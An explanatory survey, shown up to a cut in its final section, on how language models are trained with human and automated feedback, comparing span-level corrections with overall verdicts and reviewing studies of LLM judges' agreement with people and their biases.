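# Automated and Human Corrective Feedback on Parts of Model Outputs

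## Kinds of feedback and how a model learns from them

Corrective feedback on a language model's output identifies a faulty part of a response, and may also explain the fault or supply a replacement. An overall verdict judges the whole response, for example "acceptable", "7 out of 10" or "A is better than B". Developers train language models on both kinds of feedback, and both can come from people or from an automated critic, which is a model that judges, marks, criticises or corrects its own output or another model's. Some results from 2026 contradict the common view that models can take over the verdicts but corrections still need people. Interpreting those results requires being clear about what each kind of feedback contains and what "as good as a person" means.

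### One bad translation, judged several ways

A translation program renders the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!" Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* to introduce a contest for programs that judge and repair translations. The translation gets a score of 25%, which is a little worse than flawed on the scale that most of the contest's human annotators used, where 0% means broken, 33% flawed, 66% good and 100% perfect. This score rates the translation as a whole, and so would a comparison with another translation. "I don't speak Italian." is better than "I don't speak Spanish!", but it still has the wrong subject. Lambert (2025) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in a comparison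 is often just the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong.

The contest also requires spans, which are continuous stretches of text within the response, each given here with a start, an end and a severity (major or minor). The faults in this translation are "I" and "Spanish", and arguably the exclamation mark. The last item is the correction, "We don't speak Italian."

The contest's example leaves out two other forms of feedback, critiques and step labels. A critique is a written statement of what is wrong, usually tied to quoted words, such as "'parliamo' is a plural form, so the subject should be 'we', and 'italiano' means Italian." When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a step label marks whether one step is correct. If the program had reasoned that "non" negates the verb and then that "parliamo" means "I speak", the first step would be labeled correct and the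 second incorrect. According to Lambert, the usual labels are +1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect, and they apply to the step itself, regardless of whether the model is on a promising path.

These forms of feedback overlap, but none provides all the information in the others. A learner can locate a fault by comparing the original text with the correction, provided the corrector changed only what was wrong. If the corrector rewrote the whole sentence, the comparison doesn't show which part was wrong. A critique can correctly identify a fault without specifying how to fix it.

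### How much information each form carries

Information theory gives a rough way to compare how much information different kinds of feedback carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. A choice between two responses therefore carries at most one bit, however long the responses are. Picking the one faulty sentence out of 20 carries $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, if each sentence was equally likely to be faulty. Choosing a single replacement word from a vocabulary of 50,000 could add up to 15.6 bits.

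Researchers who work on training methods have also complained that verdicts carry too little information. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a pass-or-fail reward or a preference label gives "a single bit of information per rollout" (one attempt by the model). Written feedback can locate an error, name a constraint that the response broke or suggest a fix. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* argues that reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, no matter how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the attempt contains.

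These figures are upper limits, and noise reduces the information actually conveyed. A two-way verdict that is wrong a quarter of the time carries about 0.19 bits. Someone who points to the right sentence out of 20 three times in four, and otherwise to a random wrong one, conveys about 2.4 bits. The number of bits also doesn't measure usefulness. A slider from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, more than the location of one bad sentence among 20, but a learner can't tell from the slider which sentence is bad.

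Verdicts also dominate for a practical reason, which is that a preference label can be put directly into an equation. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people can convey much more per judgement in ordinary language, but that this language is hard to turn into a training signal because people speak imprecisely and cultures use language differently.

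### From preference pairs to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people judge better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual sequence, which goes like this:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers, so that it responds sensibly to a prompt $x$.
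2. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. The result is a preference pair, with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$.
3. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, partly because the reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it saw in training.

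The reward model in step 3 rests on an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

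This equation leaves out much of what a labeller knows. Lambert notes that some projects ask for preferences on an eight-point scale, from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but then reduce the answer to a binary signal for the reward model. Information about which part of a response was wrong is also lost. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that ordinary RLHF attaches the reward model's score to the last token of the response. A low score for "I don't speak Spanish!" therefore counts against the whole sentence, and the learner can work out that "don't speak" was fine only from many other attempts with other scores.

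Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs but needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective in step 4 and solve for the best possible model under it. The solution lets them write the reward of an answer in terms of how much more likely that best model is to produce it than the starting model was, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives, for a single pair,

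$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all the preference pairs. The term $s(y)$ is how much training has shifted the log-probability of answer $y$. Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting model, gives to the same answer. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and $\sigma$ is the same function as before.

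At the start the two models are identical, both shifts are 0, and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the winner by 3 and lowers that of the loser by 2, with $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5, the implied probability of the labeller's choice rises to 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among recent open models whose developers trained them with this method.

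In this formula, the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so when two answers open with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and cancel. With the pair "I don't speak Italian." and "I don't speak Spanish!", the update comes entirely from the final word and the punctuation. The "I" is also wrong, but the update doesn't correct it because both answers share it. Two answers written independently usually diverge within a few words, and from there training lowers the probability of everything in the losing answer, including the passages that were fine. A preference pair can therefore show where an error is if someone creates it by making a small repair to an answer.

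### Changing who supplies the judgement

Both routes work whether a person or a model picks the better response. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model does the labelling and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed a language model a text with two candidate responses, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the responses can sway the choice, they repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the two results. They then trained a reward model on these labels in the usual way.

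Preference data labelled by a model have the same form as human data: a prompt, two answers and a label. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as a difference between the model's probability of preferring an answer and the human probability. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while model-made data have little noise and more bias. This trade-off matters because collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias, such as a model's consistent preference for long answers.

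A model can also replace people in marking spans, labeling steps, and writing critiques and corrections. Whether its feedback is good enough has to be measured.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Person A might mark sentences 3, 8, 12 and 17 of a 20-sentence response as faulty, while an automated critic reports sentences 3, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 20. Three of the critic's six reports match A's marks, so its precision, the share of reported faults that are real, is 0.5. It found three of A's four faults, so its recall, the share of real faults that it reports, is 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6$. Sentences 5, 9 and 20 count as false alarms, which are reported faults that are not real.

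Whether 0.6 is good depends on how well a second person would do. Person B reads the same response and marks 3, 8, 14 and 17.

| Compared with person A | Precision | Recall | F1 | Same label, out of 20 sentences | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 18 (90%) | 0.69 |
| Critic | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 16 (80%) | 0.47 |
| Critic that reports nothing | undefined | 0 | 0 | 16 (80%) | 0 |

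An automated critic is usually compared with human-human agreement, which is how far two people judging the same output agree. Here that agreement is an F1 of 0.75. The critic scores lower, but its gap to human agreement is smaller than its gap to a perfect 1. The plain percentage is a poor measure when faults are rare because, as the last row shows, a critic that never reports anything ties with one that finds three faults out of four. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each marks a fault.

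F1 scores also depend on the unit being counted. Lavie and colleagues count overlap character by character, with half credit for a span that is in the right place but has the wrong severity. When Wu and colleagues had two workers mark the same answers, they rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim. Character-level and sentence-level F1 are therefore on different scales, and each needs to be reported with a human score measured in the same unit.

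### What "as well as humans" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three different achievements.

One is agreement, meaning that the critic agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or the omitted person is closer to the remaining annotators. The model passes if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it beats at least half of the people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks that the panel's agreement doesn't fall too far. By default it allows a 10% rise in disagreement, so a panel of the standard size with an agreement of 0.60 may drop to about 0.56. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, the models passed in 71, and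 in 95 when each model had its best prompt. Both tests allow for the fact that even a good human annotator would not always match the majority label.

A critic can also be tested on whether it catches known faults, which are errors that the tester has planted or has located by other means. People's opinions don't affect this score, so it can conflict with the agreement score. Suppose that sentence 5 in the example above contains a wrong date that A and B both overlooked. Reporting it lowers the critic's score on agreement but raises its score on known faults. A critic that is better than people at finding errors will therefore look worse than it is on any test that treats people's marks as the truth. A test that counts only the known faults caught can also make a critic look better than it is. A critic that flags all 20 sentences would catch every planted error, but nobody would want to use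 it.

A machine labeller can also succeed by producing a trained model as good as one trained on human preferences. Lee and colleagues measured this separately from their labeller's agreement with people. They trained one model on human preferences and one on a model's preferences, then asked human evaluators to compare the outputs. The evaluators preferred those of the machine-labelled model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. A labeller can disagree with people on many pairs and still get this result, as long as its mistakes are scattered enough for training to average them out. A labeller that agrees with people more often but always errs in the same direction may do worse, because the model can learn the error.

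A critic may pass one of these tests and fail another, or pass for one form of feedback and fail for another. In the WMT25 contest, general-purpose language models did best at ranking whole translation systems, but automated critics, all of them also built on language models, were far worse than a second human annotator at marking the faulty words.

It also matters who gives the feedback. Some judgements come from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat window, others from paid contractors given written instructions, and others from experts. Wu and colleagues used paid workers, while the annotators of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues assembled range from crowd-workers to specialists. Lambert lists as open questions whether contractors follow their instructions or their own values, and whether their preferences carry over to the people who will use the model. A critic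 that matches crowd-workers on medical answers has met a much lower standard than one that matches doctors, even if both have the same F1.

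## Overall verdicts: how closely automated judges match people

Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF with RLHF using Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023, so their numbers are out of date. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had combined human and model-generated preferences in 2022, but did not test one against the other. The Google experiment covers every step from the labelling prompt to the trained model, and later work on automated verdicts mostly varies those steps.

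### RLAIF with the models of 2023

The labelling prompt had up to four parts: task instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=", which the model completed with "1" or "2". For summaries, the best version had two steps. The model first explained which summary was better, considering coherence, accuracy and coverage, and the researchers then added that explanation to the prompt before asking for the number. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness. Including eight in the prompt reduced agreement with human labels on summaries from 77% to 70%.

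Averaging over both orders of the responses mattered a good deal, because the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest for 56%. If a labeller gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, a mild preference. The reward model learned to reproduce this averaged probability instead of a simple choice of one response over the other.

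In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model scored each finished answer, and an algorithm called REINFORCE compared that score with a predicted score. The algorithm then made every token of the answer more likely if the score was above the prediction and less likely if it was below.

In the direct variant, the labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The researchers calculated the reward by averaging the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeller gives to each, and rescaling the result to lie between −1 and 1. For example, a probability of 0.6 on a score of 7 and 0.4 on a score of 8 gives an average of 7.4 before rescaling. This method needs no reward model, which would grow less accurate as the trained model's writing changed.

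All the figures below come from human evaluators' judgments. The first two columns give the share of comparisons in which the evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model, and the last gives the share of responses they considered harmless.

| Training | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 64% |
| RLHF | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| RLAIF | 71% | 63% | 88% |
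| Direct RLAIF | 74% | 66% | – |

With its best prompts, the labeller agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Human annotators agreed with each other on the summary data 73–77% of the time, according to an earlier estimate. The comparison is biased in the labeller's favour, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summary pairs for which the human annotator had expressed high confidence.

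In the same experiment, however, reward models trained on machine labels predicted held-out human preferences less well than those trained on human labels, at 74% against 79% for summaries and 68% against 76% for helpfulness. The models trained with these two kinds of reward model still performed about equally well. Both kinds of training lengthened the summaries, from an average of 132 characters to just over 160. Lee and colleagues estimated that at equal length the 71% and 73% would fall to 59% and 61%.

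### How much of the gain came from a stronger critic

Even if machine labels work as well as human labels, judging may not be the best use of a strong model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that in popular open-source recipes GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations (the example answers for the initial fine-tuning), while the stronger GPT-4 gave the feedback. An improvement after the feedback stage might therefore come from introducing GPT-4 rather than from using it as a judge.

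To test this, they trained the same base models in two ways, using the same prompts. They trained one version of each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used DPO to train it on GPT-4's preferences for the remaining 90%. They trained the other version to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 also did the final evaluation, comparing each model's responses to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

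For most base models, training on feedback from GPT-4 after imitation of GPT-3.5 raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitation alone. But imitating GPT-4 without feedback did as well or better for every base model, and adding feedback after that helped little or not at all. The results were similar with Claude in GPT-4's place. They are more striking because the critic was also the evaluator, which should have favoured models trained on its preferences.

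Sharma and colleagues suggest that a verdict can only reward one of the answers being compared. In their toy model with 100 possible answers, a strong teacher's answers are around the 80th percentile of quality and a weak student's are around the 40th. Verdicts on pairs of the student's answers improve the student, but copying the teacher improves it more.

They don't extend the conclusion to human feedback, because people find it much easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones. The earlier Google results also limit the conclusion. When the labeller was the same size as the model in training, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries 68% of the time. For the 66% on helpful dialogue in the table above, the same model served as both labeller and starting model. A stronger critic can therefore explain much of the gain in the open-source recipes, but some gain is possible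 without one.

### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

*MindTailor* (2026) still takes its human baseline from a 2023 study in which people agreed with each other about 63% of the time when they could call a tie and 81% when ties were left out.

Recent checks compare the two kinds of agreement, but the judge's task varies from check to check. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, a grader built on GPT-5 decides whether a model's or a professional's work is better. In the other checks, the judge assesses a single item. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) it decides whether a response breaks a given rule, and in *MKA* (2026) whether a piece of work passes factual checks, such as whether a computed value is within a tolerance. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses scores from 1 to 5 for how strongly a response endorses a limitation. *How AI Models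 Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) uses labels for what a model does with its claim after a user disagrees. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) covers models' attempts to find scientific laws, and *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) covers whether two records describe the same thing.

| Source | Judge with people | People with each other |
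|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) |
| *MKA* | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | 80% with one person, 62% with the other | 56% |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | kappa 0.52 | kappa 0.54 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (validity) | kappa 0.82 | kappa 0.82–0.91 |
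| *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.90 |

In most rows, the judge is within a few points of the people. Stronger judge models do better. The judge in the last row is Claude Opus 4.7, while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.81 and 0.74. Several samples are small, including 90 items in *EUDAIMONIA* and 100 responses in the human-rights study.

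Some of the gaps are larger than they look. In *MKA* the judge reaches 96% of the human ceiling, but it disagrees with people on 3.8% of verdicts, 19 times as often as they disagree with each other (0.2%). In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* the two kappas are almost equal, but on the responses where both human coders chose the same one of four labels, the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, matched them only 44.9% of the time. This suggests that its errors are not limited to cases that people also find hard. It matched them 85.2% of the time on the coarser question of whether the model had kept or dropped its claim.

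A judge can also agree with people more than people agree with each other, as in the human-rights row. This is possible when individuals score erratically and the judge's scores are close to their average. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in German tax law gave identical scores to only 3 of 20 statements, but the automated grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average human score.

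*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results. It collected human choices on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, using five criteria that included truthfulness and overall quality. The five best judges, all models from 2025 or earlier, agreed with the human labels at a kappa of only 0.28 and called far fewer ties than people did. Each pair had one annotator and a reviewer, so we don't know how closely a second person would have matched the labels.

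### Order, length and the judge's own style

A judge's disagreements with people are partly predictable, because some judges favour a response for its position. When Mikhailov and colleagues showed twelve judges each pair of responses in both orders, the judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Small models account for most of this bias. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first position both times in 45.7% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2.2%, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. Averaging over both orders removes the bias, but it can't recover a real preference from a judge whose choice changes with the order.

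Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is often better. The same judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer response no more often than people did when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, but 9.1 percentage points more often when one response was at least twice as long.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured the effect in newer models. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. Physicians had not finished their own review of the answers, so some of that rise may reflect better answers.

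One way around the problem is to look only at pairs where the correct answer is shorter. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a generative judge (one that writes out its verdict) picked the longer, wrong answer in 34% of such pairs, and a reward model did so in 8%. The generative judge picked the longer answer in 56% of all pairs, so its choices depended on correctness to a large extent, but far from completely.

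To measure preference for a model's own style, Ansari and colleagues took each answer and subtracted the rank its author gave it from the average rank the other seven judges gave it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, the bias is 2. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, even the two Qwen models, whose answers had the worst average ranks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94. A simple count of a model's wins in its own rankings would be misleading, because the other judges may also rank its answers highly. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the panel as a whole also put its answers first, so its bias was only 0.97 places.

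The bias had little to do with the models' names. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, the bias on the same questions fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges probably respond to wording, formatting or habits of reasoning that resemble their own. In *GDPval*, too, the GPT-5 grader agreed less well with experts on the output of capable OpenAI models. A developer whose model judges its own outputs during training will therefore reward the model's existing style.

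### Why a critic that misses half the faults can pick the better response

Verdicts can be quite accurate even when the judge is poor at finding faults. Suppose response A has five faults and response B has one. The judge notices each fault independently with probability 0.5, never raises a false alarm, and prefers the response in which it noticed fewer faults.

Half the time the critic notices B's fault, and it then has to find at least two of A's five to judge correctly, which happens with probability 26/32. Otherwise it has to find only one, with probability 31/32. Averaging the two gives

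$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{26}{32}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{31}{32}=\tfrac{57}{64}\approx 0.89$$

The counts are equal in another 9% of cases. If the critic breaks these ties at random, it picks the better response 94% of the time. It still misses half of all the faults, so anyone who used its list to repair response A would leave two or three faults in place on average.

The critic does well because the gap between the responses is wide. If A has one fault and B has none, the same critic either notices the fault or guesses, and its accuracy falls to 75%. Real automated judges show a similar pattern. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compares AI systems that talk to people with dementia. Its judge matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.64, but the kappa was 0.43 when the judge compared two closely matched systems. A high agreement score may therefore depend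 heavily on easy pairs in the test.

### Pairs that differ only in correctness

Some test sets remove most of the easy cues. According to *RTLC* (2026), JudgeBench includes 350 pairs of answers that GPT-4o wrote to questions in areas such as mathematics and programming. Because the same model wrote both answers, style is little help in telling which is better. The label comes from checking which answer is right. RM-Bench uses pairs with subtle differences in content. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, a judge that relies on text similarity scored 47.5% on JudgeBench and 50.8% on RM-Bench, no better than chance.

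Some labels in these tests are also flawed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a JudgeBench pair in which both answers reach the correct result by muddled reasoning, yet one is labelled as better. In another pair, the checking program mishandled an instruction to put the answer in bold.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three current models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on about 92% of 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs that includes questions of factual accuracy and mathematics. The same three averaged 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about safety. With a gap this large, the average on either set is a poor guide to how accurate the judges will be on another task.

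### When misses are not independent

In the five-faults illustration, we assumed that the critic misses each fault independently. Suppose instead that all five faults in response A follow from one mistake, such as a wrong exchange rate that makes five prices wrong. The critic either recognises the mistake and reports all five faults or misses them all, with equal probability. It still notices B's single, unrelated fault half the time.

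The critic still finds half of all faults on average, but it now judges correctly in only 50% of cases. It ties in 25%, and in the remaining 25% it picks the response with five faults, up from less than 2% before. With ties split at random, its accuracy drops from 94% to 63%. If the critic can never detect this kind of mistake, its accuracy is 25%, well below chance, and a model trained on its verdicts learns to make the mistake.

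Adding judges improves accuracy only if they miss different faults. Three critics from the original illustration, each right 94% of the time, would reach 99% by majority vote if they erred independently, but the vote would add almost nothing if they all overlooked the same faults.

The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested are closer to the latter case, although they come from different companies. With 92% accuracy each and independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time. All three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would produce. A standard formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges,

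$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. Ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of only 0.21 and were worth 3.5.

Combining strong and weak judges gives more independent evidence but not necessarily better verdicts. A panel of six frontier and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority verdict was correct on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, slightly less often than that of the three frontier models alone.

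Developers often keep only the preference pairs on which several judges agree, to filter out mistakes. This removes mistakes that judges make separately, but not those they share. In the multilingual data of Mikhailov and colleagues, the five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (a kappa of 0.46 against 0.28), and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. In most of those comparisons, the judges preferred one response and the annotator saw a tie.

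## What people's corrections on parts of a response add to training

If people's feedback on parts of a response trained models no better than their verdicts on whole responses, it would matter little whether automated critics could supply such feedback. Three experiments compare the two kinds of feedback from people. In the first, people mark the place and type of each fault. In the second, they replace the faulty words, and in the third, they mark the place and give a reason.

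### A separate reward for each kind of fault

Wu and colleagues had a small language model, T5-large, answer questions from Wikipedia passages, and paid workers to mark the faults in its answers. The workers looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, for facts that the passages contradicted or didn't support, and for missing information. Because workers rarely agreed on exact boundaries, the researchers mapped each mark onto a larger unit. They assigned irrelevance, repetition and incoherence to sub-sentences (stretches of text between commas or semicolons), factual faults to sentences, and missing information to the whole answer.

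They then trained one reward model for each type of fault. The relevance and accuracy models score each unit +1 if they predict no fault and −1 if they predict one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score, and it was trained using the workers' rewrites of faulty answers. Of two new answers to the same question, the one that covered more of the passage sentences the rewrite was based on counted as better.

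During reinforcement learning, the reward on token $t$ is

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ runs over the three reward models and $j$ over the $L_k$ units into which model $k$ divides the answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)$ equals 1 when token $t$ is the last token of unit $j$ and 0 otherwise, so only that token receives the unit's score. $R_k$ is the score and $w_k$ is its weight, which was 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

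Suppose an answer has two relevant sentences, the first false and the second true, and a completeness score of 1. Ignoring the penalty, the last token of the first sentence gets a reward of $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, and the last token of the answer gets $0.3+0.5+0.3=1.1$. Ordinary RLHF would give one reward at the end of the answer.

The researchers also collected preferences between answers from the same workers and trained a second model on them with ordinary RLHF. Human evaluators then compared the two models on 200 questions. The model trained on marked faults gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, with the rest tied. It also made fewer factual errors and fewer relevance errors. On overall quality, evaluators preferred it in 30.5% of cases and the other model in 24.5%. That is 61 wins against 49, and a gap this large would occur by chance more than a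 quarter of the time if the models were equally good.

Ordinary RLHF may also have been a weak baseline here. Its reward model picked the answer that people preferred in only 57.2% of held-out pairs, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of its own comparisons. The reward models trained on human preferences in Google's RLAIF experiment reached 76–79%, though on different data. Wu and colleagues suggest the 57.2% figure is low because overall quality is hard to judge when two long answers have different faults. If so, the gain comes partly from asking people an easier question.

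Having several rewards also lets developers adjust the model's answers. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer from 75 to 110 tokens and made answers more factual and complete. But the rewards conflict, and removing the relevance model altogether led the language model to copy large parts of the passages.

Dividing a judgement into categories can also make a reward model less accurate. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 generated images that people had rated overall. A reward model trained directly on those ratings predicted held-out ratings better than models that first predicted qualities such as "distorted" or "captivating" and then combined them. It was also cheaper, assuming each extra rating costs the same to collect. In a second experiment, with an artificial target built from known attributes, the detailed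 scores did help. The detailed scores came from a model, not people, so this is weak evidence about human marks, but it suggests that categories help only when they cover what people care about.

### The same score, delivered sentence by sentence

A second test by Wu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the value of location. They trained GPT-2 to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The rewards came from Perspective, an automatic classifier that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. One version of the training used a single reward for the finished text $y$, equal to 1 minus its toxicity. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence brought about:

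$$R_j=\text{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-\text{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

If toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence and 0.6 after both the second and the third, and we count the empty text as 0, the three rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0. They add up to −0.6 because the intermediate scores cancel, and this total equals the single reward apart from a constant. The two versions therefore rank finished texts the same way, but only the sentence-level rewards show that the second sentence raised the toxicity most.

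The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. Across prompts, this score averaged 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 after training with one overall reward, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell faster and the text stayed more fluent. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so most contained only a few sentences, and the benefit might be larger for long responses. However, the same classifier supplied the rewards and measured the outcome. No people marked the text, so the experiment also does not show whether human marking is needed.

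### Rewriting the false parts

Feedback that only locates an error leaves the model to find better text by trial and error. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to supply the better text as well. Annotators read a model's descriptions of images and rewrote only the false segments, such as mentions of objects not in the picture. This produced 1,400 examples, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Each example pairs the original description with the corrected one, which is marked as preferred.

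Yu and colleagues argue that two independently written responses differ in the qualities people prefer, in superficial habits that happen to go with those qualities, and in random variation in wording. A model can learn the habits by mistake, and it needs a lot of data to average out the random variation. When one response is instead a small correction of the other, most of the superficial and random differences disappear.

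In ordinary DPO, though, the few corrected words are a small part of the total, because the log-probability of a response is a plain sum over its tokens. Yu and colleagues replaced that sum with a weighted average:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in U}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{i\in C}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma|C|$$

$U$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $C$ is the set of corrected ones. $\gamma$ is the extra weight on corrected tokens, set to 5. Dividing by $N$ stops longer responses from getting higher scores. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. In a description with 60 unchanged tokens and 5 corrected ones, the corrected tokens carry $5/65$, or 8%, of the weight under plain DPO and $25/85$, or 29%, under this version.

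The headline result is a 34.8% relative fall in the hallucination rate, counting only false statements about objects. Annotators found such statements in 33.6% of 146 responses from the starting model and in 21.9% after training. Training also included VQAv2, a standard set of human-written answers to questions about images, so the fall can't be attributed to the corrections alone. The table gives the share of responses containing each kind of error.

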